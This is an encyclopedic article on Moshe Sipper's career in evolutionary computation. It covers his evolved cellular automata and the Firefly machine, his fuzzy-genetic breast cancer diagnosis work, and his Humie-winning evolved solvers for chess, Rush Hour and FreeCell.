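# Moshe Sipper: A Career in Evolutionary Computation

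## Who is Moshe Sipper, and what is evolutionary computation?

Moshe Sipper is a computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beersheba, Israel. Most of his work is in evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that uses inheritance, random variation and selection, ideas borrowed from biology, to search for solutions to problems. Over three decades he has applied it to grids of simple computing cells, artificial players of chess and solitaire, whole computer programs and, lately, images that fool neural networks. He has won six Humies for this work, which are annual awards for evolutionary computation results that compete with human work. He also writes fiction and popular science, and has written 17 books, according to his *Bio*.

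### Career

Sipper took a B.A. in computer science at the Technion in Haifa, then an M.Sc. and a Ph.D. at Tel Aviv University, where he finished his thesis in 1995. According to Sipper's *Résumé* (2024), he was a teaching assistant there from 1991 and an instructor from 1993. Before turning to evolution, he published papers in the early 1990s at venues for pattern recognition and neural networks, according to the *Moshe Sipper* page on the bibliography site CSAuthors. By 1994 he was publishing on the evolution of cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each update their state based on their current state and those of their neighbours.

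In 1995 he moved to Switzerland as a senior researcher at the Logic Systems Laboratory of EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He stayed until 2001 and worked on machines that evolve. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded his method, cellular programming, with three successive grants totaling 555,000 francs. In 1999 he won EPFL's Latsis Prize.

He joined Ben-Gurion University in 2001 as a senior lecturer, rose to associate professor within the year, and became a full professor in 2008. Until 2005 he was also a visiting professor at his old laboratory in Lausanne, and over the same years he held a Swiss National Science Foundation professorship worth 1.35 million francs. From 2016 to 2020 he was a visiting professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Biomedical Informatics.

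Sipper is now a full professor and principal investigator in the Institute for Applied AI Research, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Moshe Sipper* page. The institute is part of the new Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science, which has five research institutes instead of departments, Ynetnews reports in *Ben-Gurion University professor recommended for UN global panel on artificial intelligence*. The institute's 20 scientists aim to turn AI research into working systems in fields from healthcare to finance, the university explains in *Institute for Applied AI Research*. In 2026 the university gave Sipper its Research Excellence Award.

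Sipper's teaching has changed along with his research. His *Teaching* page lists past courses on evolutionary algorithms, evolution and artificial life, and evolving game players. None of his current course titles contains the word "evolution"; the spring course is Applied Machine Learning. His *Research* page still lists evolutionary computation among his current interests, now alongside deep learning and machine learning.

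Sipper did most of this work with others. Early on he worked with Eytan Ruppin of Tel Aviv University, and in *Co-evolving architectures for cellular machines* (1997) they evolved the connections between cells together with the cells' rules. In Lausanne his main colleagues were Daniel Mange, Eduardo Sanchez and Marco Tomassini. All three co-wrote *A Phylogenetic, Ontogenetic, and Epigenetic View of Bio-Inspired Hardware Systems* (Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues, 1997), on hardware modelled on how living things evolve, grow and learn. Of his forty graduate students, the most important for the Beersheba years are Ami Hauptman, who worked with him on chess; Achiya Elyasaf, on the card game FreeCell; and Michael Orlov, on the evolution of Java programs. In Pennsylvania he worked with Jason Moore, and they went on to publish several methods for combining machine-learning models. Raz Lapid, another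 former student, co-wrote much of his recent work on deep networks and how to attack them.

Most of these biographical facts come from Sipper's own pages and résumé, and outside sources confirm some of them. Hayadan (2008), an Israeli science news site, reported on him as a professor of computer science at Ben-Gurion University and a repeat prizewinner, though it spelled his name "Ziper". Some third-party profiles get his degrees wrong. For example, the ranking site Academic Influence, in *Moshe Sipper*, places his bachelor's degree at Tel Aviv University instead of the Technion. Sipper's own lists are also inconsistent. For one Israel Science Foundation grant, which ran from 2016 to 2020, his résumé lists $260,000 and his research page lists $168,000.

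### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates the better ones. A candidate's fitness is the number that measures how well it solves the problem.

The idea is older than Sipper's career. Several groups came to it independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Two German engineers, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, at first threw dice to choose mutations. Sipper built on the genetic algorithm, a version whose candidates are usually strings of fixed length. It comes from the American computer scientist John Holland. As Sipper (1997) explains in *Evolution of Parallel Cellular Machines*, Holland wanted to study how adaptation happens in nature and bring its mechanisms into computers, rather than solve engineering problems.

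The programmer first chooses how to encode a candidate solution. In a genetic algorithm, each candidate is represented by a string of symbols, often 0s and 1s, called a genome. The search space is the set of all possible genomes. The programmer also supplies a fitness function, which scores any genome. The computer then creates the first population of genomes, usually at random. In the 1990s, a typical population held between 50 and 1,000 genomes.

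The algorithm then runs in rounds called generations. In each one, it scores every candidate and picks parents, favoring better candidates. In Holland's original scheme, the chance of being picked is proportional to fitness, so a candidate with fitness 6 is three times as likely to become a parent as one with fitness 2. Weak candidates are still picked sometimes. With a certain probability, the algorithm then applies crossover, cutting two parents at the same random point and swapping the pieces to make two children. Otherwise, it copies the parents unchanged. Finally, mutation flips each symbol with some small probability. The children form the new population, and the process repeats until some candidate is good enough or the generations run out.

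For example, suppose the goal is a string of six 1s, and fitness is the number of 1s. Selection has picked the parents 110010 (fitness 3) and 001111 (fitness 4), and the cut falls after the third bit. Joining the front of the first parent to the back of the second gives the child 110111, whose fitness of 5 is higher than either parent's. The leftover pieces give 001010, with fitness 2.

The children have seven 1s between them, as their parents did. Crossover added none, but it distributed them unevenly, so selection will make 110111 much more likely than its sibling to have offspring in the next generation. Luck plays a large part, because the same parents would have produced 111111 if the cut had fallen one place earlier. Mutating the third bit of 110111 would also produce 111111, but at a rate of one in a thousand per bit (the rate in a similar example in Sipper's book), most copies would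 remain unchanged. Mutation is still necessary, because if every string in the population had a 0 in third place, crossover could not put a 1 there.

Finding six 1s doesn't require evolution, because there are only 64 possible strings and a computer can try them all. With 100 bits there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings, far too many to try. The toy problem is also unusually easy because each correct bit raises the fitness whatever the other bits are. In a circuit or a chess program, a change may help only in combination with another change, so fitness improves much less steadily.

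The algorithm is also not guaranteed to succeed. In a four-string example that Sipper borrows from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one generation raises the average fitness from 3 to 3.5 but loses the best string, which had a fitness of 6. A common remedy is elitism, which means copying the best few candidates into the next generation unchanged.

*EC-KitY* (Sipper, Halperin and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced his group's free Python library for evolutionary computation, lists several reasons to search this way. The central one is that an evolutionary algorithm can work without a gradient. Most modern machine learning computes a gradient, the direction in which to nudge each number in a model so that its error shrinks. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, so it can work on problems where no gradient exists or where nobody can obtain it. It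 also suits design problems, where the aim is to produce a new object from scratch. This is an enthusiast's list, and it omits how much computation the method can require. Every candidate in every generation needs a fitness evaluation, and if one evaluation means playing a hundred games of chess, the computing time adds up quickly. Sipper acknowledged this in 1997, when he called the implementation of such algorithms "quite costly in many cases".

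### Genetic programming

In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs, often written as trees. The tree for the formula (x + 1) × y, for example, has a multiplication sign at the top with two branches below it. One branch leads to y and the other to a plus sign, which branches to x and 1. The programmer chooses the building blocks that the algorithm assembles. In EC-KitY, the default blocks are the four arithmetic operations, the variables x, y and z, and the numbers 0, 1 and −1.

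Selection works as before, except that the algorithm now measures a candidate's fitness by running it. Crossover swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of the other, instead of cutting two strings at the same place. For example, if the parents are (x + 1) × y and z − (x × x), swapping the branches x + 1 and x × x produces the children (x × x) × y and z − (x + 1). Both are valid formulas, which makes trees much more convenient than program text, where splicing two programs at random points rarely produces one that runs. Mutation typically replaces a branch with a new random one.

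Programs can grow because the branches being swapped can differ in size, whereas the basic genetic algorithm uses fixed-length strings. Evolution can therefore discover the shape of a solution as well as its details. Trees can also accumulate useless code, called bloat, which EC-KitY has a setting to penalize.

The library's standard demonstration is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Sipper and colleagues show one evolved tree with an average error of about 10<sup>−14</sup>, which is effectively zero. The run took four minutes, or nine seconds when set to stop once the answer was good enough. A more elaborate configuration in the same paper uses 200 programs over up to 500 generations, which means scoring up to 100,000 programs for a small arithmetic problem.

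Genetic programming can also represent programs as structures other than trees. In Cartesian genetic programming, a variant that Lapid and Sipper have used, the program is a grid of numbered nodes and the genome is a row of integers. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023) gives an example whose working part is 101 330 042 250. In each group, the first digit specifies a function from a table and the other two specify the nodes that supply its inputs, so changing one digit can produce a different formula. The four groups multiply x by −1, raise the number e to that power, add 1, and take the reciprocal. The result is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), the sigmoid function used in neural networks.

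### Coevolution

So far a candidate's fitness has depended only on the candidate and the problem. The string 110111 scores 5 no matter what else is in the population. In coevolution, fitness depends on other candidates that are evolving too.

The relation can be competitive, as when game players gain fitness by beating one another, or cooperative, with each population supplying one part of a solution. One cooperative method in Sipper and colleagues' survey sorts data into classes, keeping a separate population of formula trees for each class. A tree cannot classify anything by itself, so to score it, the algorithm teams it with the best tree of the previous generation from every other population, runs the team on the data, converts the outputs into probabilities, and measures how far they are from the right answers. Only the tree under test receives the score. Another method in the survey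 also keeps one population per class, but it is not coevolution because each population evolves on its own.

A tree can lose fitness without changing, because its partners have changed. This makes progress harder to measure, since scores from generation 10 and generation 50 come from different tests. The advantage is that evolution can produce parts that fit one another.

Sipper's Lausanne work uses a tighter form of the same idea. In *Programming Cellular Machines by Cellular Programming*, he evolves the cells within a single grid, each with its own rule and fitness. A standard genetic algorithm for designing cellular automata would instead treat each complete grid as one candidate and score it independently of its rivals. In Sipper's method, a cell ends up in the right state only if its neighbours pass it the right information, and their rules are changing too.

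## How did he evolve computing machines in Tel Aviv and Lausanne?

Sipper's first evolved machines were cellular automata. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann devised the model in the 1940s, and von Neumann used it to study what a machine needs to reproduce itself. Each cell in the automaton is in one of a few states, often 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and a table, called its rule, gives each cell's next state. In the ordinary, uniform kind, every cell has the same rule.

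In the simplest version, the cells form a ring, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of the neighbours on either side. Three two-state cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule sets the next state for each one. A rule is therefore a list of eight bits, and there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules, each numbered by reading its bits as a binary number. Five of them matter here. Each column heading gives the states of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, and the entry below it is the cell's next state.

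| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 226 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 224 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 234 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 184 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Useful rules are hard to find because the task usually concerns the whole grid, while each cell has only local information. The standard test is the density task. The grid starts with a random mix of 0s and 1s, and after a fixed number of steps every cell must show whichever state was in the majority at the start. An ordinary program would count the 0s and 1s, but a cell can't do this because it reads only three of the 149 cells.

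The obvious rule to try is rule 232, in which each cell takes the majority state of the three cells it reads. It fails because two adjacent cells in the same state always form a majority and never change again, so the grid soon freezes into stripes. In one run in Sipper's 1997 book, the share of 1s fell from 40% to 32% and stuck there, when it should have gone to zero. Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed a much better but far less obvious rule by hand in 1978, which needs cells that read three neighbours on each side. A cell in state 0 takes the majority state of itself and the first and third cells to its left, and a cell in state 1 does the same with the cells to its right.

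### Universal computation with two rules

Sipper studied non-uniform cellular automata, in which cells need not all follow the same rule. In Tel Aviv, where he finished his thesis on them in 1995, he worked on how many distinct rules a grid needs for universal computation, the ability to run any program given enough time and space. Edgar Codd had proved in 1968 that one rule is not enough if cells have two states, each cell reads only itself and its four immediate neighbours, and the starting pattern is finite.

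Sipper first built the parts of a computer from ten rules. Four of them pass a signal up, down, left or right, so a line of cells following these rules works as a wire. Another computes NAND, a logic operation that is enough to build all the others. Four compute exclusive-or, which lets two wires cross without mixing their signals, and the last leaves its cell unchanged. He then reduced the ten rules to six by making the wires from exclusive-or cells too.

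Memory was harder, because a universal computer needs unlimited storage and the starting pattern has to be finite. Sipper used two endless columns of cells, each of which stores a number as the count of 0s at the bottom. The columns follow a rule that E. R. Banks had published in 1970, and the cells around them follow a second, "background" rule. Banks' rule can also run the rest of the computer, so the whole machine needs only two rules, which is the minimum by Codd's proof.

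Using fewer rules requires more intricate components, and Sipper designed all of them by hand. The result showed that making a grid slightly non-uniform can increase its computing power, but it provided no method for finding the rules for a new task.

### Cellular programming

Other researchers had already used genetic algorithms to find uniform rules. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues kept a population of 100 rules for the density task, ran each on 100 to 300 starting patterns, ranked all the rules, and bred new ones from the population.

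Cellular programming, the coevolutionary method that Sipper developed in Lausanne, uses a single grid, and the cells in that grid are the population. The pseudo-code in Sipper's book comes down to this:

1. Give every cell a random rule.
2. Fill the grid with a random pattern of 0s and 1s, and run it for about as many steps as it has cells.
3. Give one point to each cell that ends in the correct state.
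4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the grid has run on 300 starting patterns.
5. Let each cell compare its score with its neighbours' scores. If no neighbour did better, the cell keeps its rule. If one did, the cell copies that neighbour's rule. If two did, it takes a crossover of their two rules. New rules then mutate, at a rate of one in a thousand per bit.
6. Reset the scores and go back to step 2.

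Suppose a cell scores 180 out of 300, its left neighbour 210 and its right neighbour 240. The cell replaces its own rule with a cross of theirs, perhaps taking the first three bits from the left and the last five from the right. If the right neighbour had scored only 170, the cell would have copied the left neighbour's rule. In larger neighbourhoods, a cell may have more than two fitter neighbours, and the algorithm then crosses two of them chosen at random.

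Each cell needs information only from its neighbors, which later made the method convenient to build as a circuit. Unlike a standard genetic algorithm, it never ranks the whole population or mates distant candidates. The search space is far larger than for uniform rules, because choosing one of 256 rules for each of 149 cells gives 2<sup>1192</sup> possible grids.

### What the evolved grids could do

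There are only 256 uniform rules, so Sipper could test every one on the density task. The best was rule 232, the local majority vote, which scored 0.83. Evolved non-uniform grids of 149 cells reached 0.93. Evolution reached 0.99 on two-dimensional grids, where each cell has four neighbours. Sipper reported this result in *The evolution of parallel cellular machines* (1997), a journal paper that applies the method to six tasks, including random number generation.

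In one of the evolved 149-cell grids, 146 cells follow rule 226, two follow rule 224 and one follows rule 234. Sipper describes the other three cells as buffers that correct passing signals, and the rule tables show how they do this.

Rule 226 works like traffic. Each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the left whenever that cell is empty. The number of cars never changes, so rule 226 can't fill or empty the grid by itself. The cells with other rules, 224 and 234, can change the number. If a 224 cell and its left neighbour are both empty, a car arriving from the right disappears. The 234 cell adds cars: if a car drives off it with another car right behind, a copy stays in the cell. When 1s are in the minority, the traffic soon spreads out until no two cars touch, so only the 224 cells have any effect, and they empty the grid. When 1s are in the majority, the gaps spread out instead, and the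 234 cell fills the grid. Mistakes are still possible before the traffic settles, because a 224 cell may remove 1s from a grid where they hold only a narrow majority.

No one designed this elegant solution, but its score of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds. The score is the share of cells in the correct state at the end, averaged over 300 runs, so a nearly correct grid still scores high. Sipper also spread the starting densities evenly between 0 and 1, so many patterns had large, easy majorities. A grid whose cells never changed would score 0.75, because the majority state fills three quarters of the cells on average, and rule 226 alone scores exactly the same.

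A harder test sets each cell by a coin flip, which typically gives about 74 or 75 ones out of 149, give or take six, and counts only completely correct answers. The hand-made rule from 1978 scores 0.98 on Sipper's measure but classifies only about 82% of random patterns correctly, according to Capcarrère, Sipper and Tomassini (1996), in *Two-state, r = 1 Cellular Automaton that Classifies Density*. The evolved grid's 0.93 is therefore not a success rate, but it can be compared with the 0.83, because Sipper scored the evolved grids and the uniform rules in the same way.

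### Perfect classification, with a different output

Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no uniform rule for two-state cells can get every case right, no matter how many neighbours each cell reads. Their proof assumes the usual output, in which all cells end up in the same state. Capcarrère and colleagues changed that requirement and found that rule 184 then makes no mistakes.

Rule 184 is the mirror image of rule 226, so its cars drive right. In a ring of seven cells that starts as 1110000, only the front car can move at first, which gives 1101000, and the next step gives 1010100. Two 0s are now side by side but no two 1s are, so 0s were in the majority. Capcarrère and colleagues proved that this always works. After half as many steps as there are cells, rounded up, the grid alternates between 0 and 1 except for one or more blocks of the majority state. If the start was an exact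 tie, it alternates all the way round. When they tried all 256 rules on 1,000 random patterns, rules 184 and 226 were correct on every one, and the next best rules were correct on 60%.

Whether this counts as solving the density task depends on who has to read the answer. In the original version, any single cell shows it. With rule 184, an observer has to search the grid for a matching pair of cells or wait for one to drift past a fixed spot. Capcarrère and colleagues replied that their output is no more complex than the original, in the formal sense that a machine with a small, fixed memory can recognize either. That is true, but the observer still has to do some of the work.

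Fuks (1997), in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, solved the problem by applying rule 184 and then rule 232. Rule 232, a local majority vote, freezes when it starts from a random pattern, but once rule 184 has broken up the minority, it can spread the surviving blocks over the whole ring. Capcarrère and Sipper (2001), in *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata*, proved that a single rule must keep the density of 1s constant to classify perfectly. Such a rule needs a different form of output, because ending in all 0s or all 1s usually changes the density.

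Other researchers continued to study the task after Sipper's work on it. In *Solving the Density Classification Task Using Cellular Automaton 184 with Memory*, Stone and Bull (2019) gave the cells of rule 184 a form of memory and nearly matched the best known rules that read three neighbours on each side.

### The Firefly machine

Sipper had run all these experiments as simulations on ordinary computers. The aim in Lausanne was to build machines that evolve by themselves, which he called "evolware". *The Firefly Machine* (Sipper, Goeke and colleagues, 1997) describes a circuit board that did this. It had 56 cells in a ring, and its only external connection was a power cable.

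The board used field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic and wiring the user sets after manufacture by loading a string of bits. Each cell stored its eight-bit rule in eight one-bit memories. It also had a counter for its score and two comparators, which compared that score with its two neighbours' scores. The cells shared a random number generator on the board. To save circuitry, the engineers left out mutation and replaced the usual crossover with one that takes each bit from either parent at random. They reported no loss in performance.

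Firefly's task was synchronization. From any starting pattern, all its cells had to end up flashing on and off together, as some swarms of fireflies do. Each cell earned a point if its last four states were 0, 1, 0, 1. In simulations with 149 cells, the best uniform rules had scored 0.84 on this task, while most runs of cellular programming produced grids that synchronized on every pattern Sipper tried, although he had no proof that they always would.

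Firefly processed 13,000 starting patterns a second, compared with 60 for a high-performance workstation of the time. At those speeds, evolving a grid over 300,000 patterns takes 23 seconds on Firefly and 83 minutes on the workstation.

Sipper also tested in simulation how well evolved grids withstand faults. He made cells update wrongly at random and compared the result with a fault-free run. The grids stayed close to the fault-free run when each cell's chance of an error was below about 1 in 2,000 per step, or about one wrong update every 13 steps in a grid of 149 cells. At 1 in 100, the errors overwhelmed the computation.

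Firefly was autonomous only in a narrow sense, because its builders chose the task, wired the scoring into the circuit and decided when to stop. Sipper and colleagues acknowledged this by placing it third in a list of four kinds of evolvable hardware. In the first and simplest kind, evolution happens entirely in software and the engineer loads the finished design onto a chip. The second still runs the algorithm in software but tests the candidates on a real circuit. Firefly, as the third kind, carried out every operation in hardware. The fourth, which nobody had built, would be a population of circuits evolving in an open environment with no preset goal.

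### Evolution, development and learning

The Lausanne group saw evolution as one of three ways hardware could imitate life, and in their 1997 survey Sipper and colleagues arranged the field along these three axes. Phylogeny, the axis to which Firefly belongs, is the evolution of a genetic program over generations. Ontogeny is the development of one organism from its own genome, and its engineering counterparts are circuits that copy or repair themselves. Epigenesis is learning from the environment during a lifetime, as in artificial neural networks. Sipper and colleagues hoped for machines that would combine all three.

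Their main example of development was embryonics, short for "embryonic electronics". In this project, Daniel Mange and others at the laboratory built circuits from identical artificial cells, each a plastic box with a processor and a memory. Every cell stored the genome of the whole machine. It worked out its coordinates in the grid and carried out the gene for that position, much as a liver cell and a skin cell use different parts of the same DNA. Because every cell had the whole genome, a spare could take over from a broken one by reading a different gene. The boxes had a "KILL" button to trigger this repair.

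According to the survey, most evolved digital circuits were worse than those that engineers designed by conventional methods. A more basic problem was that, to score a candidate for a well-defined logic circuit, the algorithm needs a complete table of correct outputs, and an engineer who has that table can simply store it in a memory chip, which may well be faster and cheaper. This objection has less force where nobody can write down all the answers in advance, as with a robot in an unfamiliar place, and the survey described such robots as a natural application.

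### Diagnosing breast cancer

Medical diagnosis is another problem without a complete table of answers. In 1999, the year of his Latsis Prize, Sipper and his laboratory colleague Carlos Andrés Peña-Reyes published work on the Wisconsin breast cancer diagnosis problem, a standard test for diagnostic programs. *A fuzzy-genetic approach to breast cancer diagnosis* (Peña-Reyes and Sipper, 1999) combined an evolutionary algorithm with fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can be partly "low" and partly "high" instead of strictly one or the other.

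A fuzzy system makes decisions with rules such as "if this measurement is low and that one is high, then the tumour is benign". The evolutionary algorithm automates the work of choosing the rules and setting where "low" shades into "high". The advantage over a neural network is that a doctor can read the finished rules and disagree with them. Readable systems are often less accurate, but Peña-Reyes and Sipper (1999), in *Designing Breast Cancer Diagnostic Systems via a Hybrid Fuzzy-Genetic Methodology*, reported the highest classification performance anyone had shown on the problem.

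Peña-Reyes and Sipper (2001) soon switched to cooperative coevolution in *Fuzzy CoCo* and beat their own earlier result with less computation. Both records are for a single benchmark, so they are evidence about the search method more than about how the systems would perform in a clinic.

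## What did his group evolve at Ben-Gurion University, and why did it win awards?

In Beersheba, Sipper's group turned from machines to software and evolved players for board games, simulated tank battles and puzzles. Games suit an evolutionary algorithm because playing them produces a score that can serve as fitness. Evolved players are also easy to test against existing opponents, both people and programs. Five of Sipper's six Humie awards are for games and puzzles.

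### What the Humies reward

The Humies began in 2004 and are held at GECCO, a leading annual conference on evolutionary computation. Entrants must have published their result in roughly the year before the deadline, according to *Humies Awards*, a page by SIGEVO, the professional group behind the conference. On the entry form, they list the criteria they believe their result meets, explain why it meets each one, and argue why it should beat the other entries. Finalists present their work at the conference or send a ten-minute video, according to the Humies (2025) call for entries, and judges pick the winners.

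Until 2026, a HUMIE entry had to meet at least one of eight criteria. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014), which Sipper co-wrote, counted how many of the first 42 winners met each criterion. Most of these winners met several.

| | The result… | Winners, 2004–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A | is a past patented invention, improves on one, or could earn a patent today | 10 |
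| B | equals or beats one that a peer-reviewed journal published as new science | 20 |
| C | equals or beats one in an archive that international experts maintain | 8 |
| D | is publishable as new science, however it came about | 29 |
| E | equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem with a record of steady improvement | 25 |
| F | equals or beats one that counted as an achievement when it was first discovered | 25 |
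| G | solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 |
| H | wins or holds its own in a regulated competition with people or their programs | 9 |

Some of these criteria are much easier to meet than others. Criterion F, for example, allows comparison with an achievement that may be decades old. In 2026 the organizers cut the list to four stricter criteria, according to the Humies' page *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*. An entry now has to be a patentable invention, a scientific result published in a journal in its own right, better than the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem, or the winner of a regulated competition. All of Sipper's awards came under the older rules.

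### The six awards

The site's list of winners confirms all six awards on Sipper's own list:

| Year | Award | What the group evolved | Co-authors | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bronze | Players of backgammon, chess endgames and Robocode | Azaria, Hauptman, Shichel, Ziserman | $500 |
| 2007 | Silver | A search algorithm for mate-in-n chess problems | Hauptman | $3,000 |
| 2008 | Bronze | A classifier of defects on semiconductor wafers | Glazer | $2,000 |
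| 2009 | Bronze | Solvers for the puzzle Rush Hour | Hauptman, Elyasaf, Karmon | $1,000 |
| 2011 | Gold | Solvers for FreeCell | Elyasaf, Hauptman | $5,000 |
| 2013 | Gold (one of two) | Better solvers for FreeCell | Elyasaf, Hauptman | $4,000 |

Only six of the 42 winners in the first decade were about games, and Sipper's group had nearly all of them. His one award outside games was for the defect classifier, a joint project with a partner from the semiconductor industry. Kannappan and colleagues describe it as a marked improvement over the classifiers people had developed.

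Some of his other entries won nothing, including an edge detector for photographs in 2009 and a simulated racing driver in 2011. The second FreeCell project did not win in 2012 but won gold a year later, after a journal published it.

### Backgammon, tanks and chess

The 2005 award covered three games, and genetic programming evolved the player's strategy in each. For backgammon, Azaria and Sipper's *GP-Gammon* (2005) compared players that trained against a fixed program with players that coevolved by playing one another. The coevolved players did better, and the best of them won 62.4% of 1,000 games against Pubeval, a standard benchmark program. Pubeval was far from the strongest player available. Its author, Gerald Tesauro, had already built the much better TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing itself.

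The chess opponent was stronger. Hauptman and Sipper's *GP-EndChess* (2005) evolved players for endgames, which have few pieces left and are a much smaller problem than a full game. The players drew against Crafty, which had come fourth in the 2004 World Computer Chess Championship, and won or drew against a strategy based on human expertise.

In Robocode, programmers write code that controls a simulated tank and enter it in an online league. Shichel, Ziserman and Sipper's *GP-Robocode* (2005) placed third out of 27 in a category for very short programs. This result is the best evidence of the three because the group did not run the contest and the opponents were other people's entries.

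Hauptman and Sipper won the 2007 award for evolving the search itself. A mate-in-n problem asks for a move that forces checkmate within n moves, whatever the opponent does. A chess program solves it by examining sequences of moves and replies, and its performance depends mostly on how well it chooses which sequences to skip. On the hardest problems, the evolved algorithms examined 47% fewer positions than Crafty. They aren't necessarily faster, because they may spend longer on each position.

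The group next evolved solvers for Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars and trucks around a crowded six-by-six parking lot to let one car out. Ordinary search could solve every board in their first test set, so they used coevolution to find harder ones. The evolved solvers then examined far fewer positions than ordinary search did. FreeCell was a much harder test because ordinary search hardly works on it.

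### Why FreeCell is hard to search

FreeCell is a solitaire game in which all 52 cards lie face up in eight piles. The player must move them to four foundations, one per suit, in order from ace to king. Only the exposed card of a pile can move. It can go to its foundation if it is next in order, onto a card of the opposite colour that is one higher, or into one of four free cells, which hold one card each. Microsoft included 32,000 numbered deals with Windows 95. All but number 11982 can be solved, and researchers use the deals as a standard test.

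FreeCell involves no luck after the deal, so a computer could in principle try every sequence of moves. But even with only five legal moves at each step, there are almost ten million sequences of ten moves, and the solutions in the group's experiments averaged more than 150 moves. In *GA-FreeCell*, Elyasaf, Hauptman and Sipper (2011) first tried a standard search that goes one level deeper each time it fails. It solved virtually none of the deals, even with two gigabytes of memory.

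A search like this needs a heuristic, a quick formula that estimates how far a position is from the solution, so that the program can examine promising positions first. Heuristics range from perfect ones, which would lead the program straight to the solution, to ones so bad that the program would do better without them.

George Heineman wrote the best published solver at the time. For each foundation, his heuristic finds the next card due there and counts the cards on top of it. If the four counts are 3, 0, 5 and 2, the estimate is 10. It doubles to 20 if there is no free cell or empty pile, because the cards are then harder to dig out.

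Heineman paired this heuristic with staged deepening. The program takes the most promising position, looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and keeps only the positions at that distance. It ranks them with the heuristic and repeats from the best one, periodically clearing its record of visited positions to free memory. It can discard this much information because most positions can be won in several ways and many moves are irreversible. The method solved 96% of the deals.

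### What the group evolved

Elyasaf and his colleagues kept Heineman's search and evolved a better heuristic for it. They wrote eight more formulas by hand, such as the number of cards not yet on the foundations and the number of free cells available. None of the eight could guide the search well by itself, so the group combined them with Heineman's into a weighted sum:

H = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>9</sub>h<sub>9</sub>

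Each h is the value of one formula, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each w is its weight. A candidate in the genetic algorithm was a list of nine weights. In one of the best solvers, a single formula had a weight of 0.77 and no other had more than 0.09. The dominant formula, which other good solvers relied on less, compares the average value of the exposed cards in the piles with that of the top cards on the foundations.

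To score a candidate, the program ran the full search on several deals and measured how many fewer positions it examined than with Heineman's heuristic. A reduction of 70% gave a fitness of 0.7. If the search took longer than two minutes, the candidate got zero for that deal.

The main difficulty was choosing the training deals. With ten random deals per test, fitness fluctuated widely. *Evolutionary Design of FreeCell Solvers* (Elyasaf, Hauptman and Sipper, 2012) describes later experiments in which the group trained solvers on easy deals and then hard ones, but the solvers lost the ability to play the earlier kinds. The best set of weights from this training solved only 17,748 of the 32,000 deals.

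A form of coevolution based on work by the computer scientist Danny Hillis solved the problem. A second population consisted of sets of six deals, drawn from 1,000 training deals. Each solver played two of the sets, and a set gained fitness when solvers found it hard. The deals had to be grouped because solvers evolved against single deals either failed to improve or became specialists. Sets of six rewarded solvers that could handle variety. The sets evolved only once every five generations, to give the solvers time to adapt.

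### From weights to policies

A single list of weights applies to the whole game, although a good opening position may look quite different from a good late one. In its second project, the group used genetic programming to evolve policies, which are ordered lists of rules. Each policy had five rules, each with a condition and its own nine weights. The solver used the weights of the first rule whose condition was true, or a default set if none was.

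Many conditions depended on the phase of the game, which the program estimated as g/(g + h), where g is the number of moves so far and h is a heuristic's estimate of the distance left. For example, after ten moves with an estimate of five left, the phase is 10/15, or about 0.67. In one published policy, the third rule applies when a phase estimate reaches 0.63, and the rule gives most of its weight to the highest card on any foundation. Its condition contains the same test three times, which is a small example of bloat.

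The table compares the solvers on all 32,000 deals. The last three columns are averages over the deals that each solver managed to solve.

| Heuristic | Deals solved | Share | Positions searched | Seconds | Moves in solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heineman's | 30,859 | 96.43% | 1,780,216 | 44.45 | 255 |
| Evolved weights (2011) | 31,475 | 98.36% | 230,345 | 2.95 | 151 |
| Evolved policy (2012) | 31,888 | 99.65% | 385,568 | 2.61 | 177 |

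The evolved weights cut the search by 87% and the time by 93%. The policy searched more on average than the weights did, probably because it also solved harder deals. It left 112 deals unsolved, including the impossible one, while the weights left 525. The 32,000 deals included the training deals, but results on the other 31,000 were very similar, so the solvers had not just adapted to their training deals.

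Ordinary genetic programming, which evolved one tree to do everything, did worse than Heineman's heuristic. Elyasaf and colleagues suggest that the fixed structure of a policy helped because it separates classifying positions from scoring them. The 2012 paper won a 2015 award for outstanding papers in its journal, according to Ben-Gurion University's *IEEE CIS Outstanding TCIAIG Journal Paper Award* page.

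### How much does "human-competitive" prove?

Before the Humies existed, Sipper wrote about how to judge experiments in evolutionary computation in a 2000 essay, *A Success Story or an Old Wives' Tale?* The FreeCell entries show why judging them is difficult. The authors chose the baselines, and their conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

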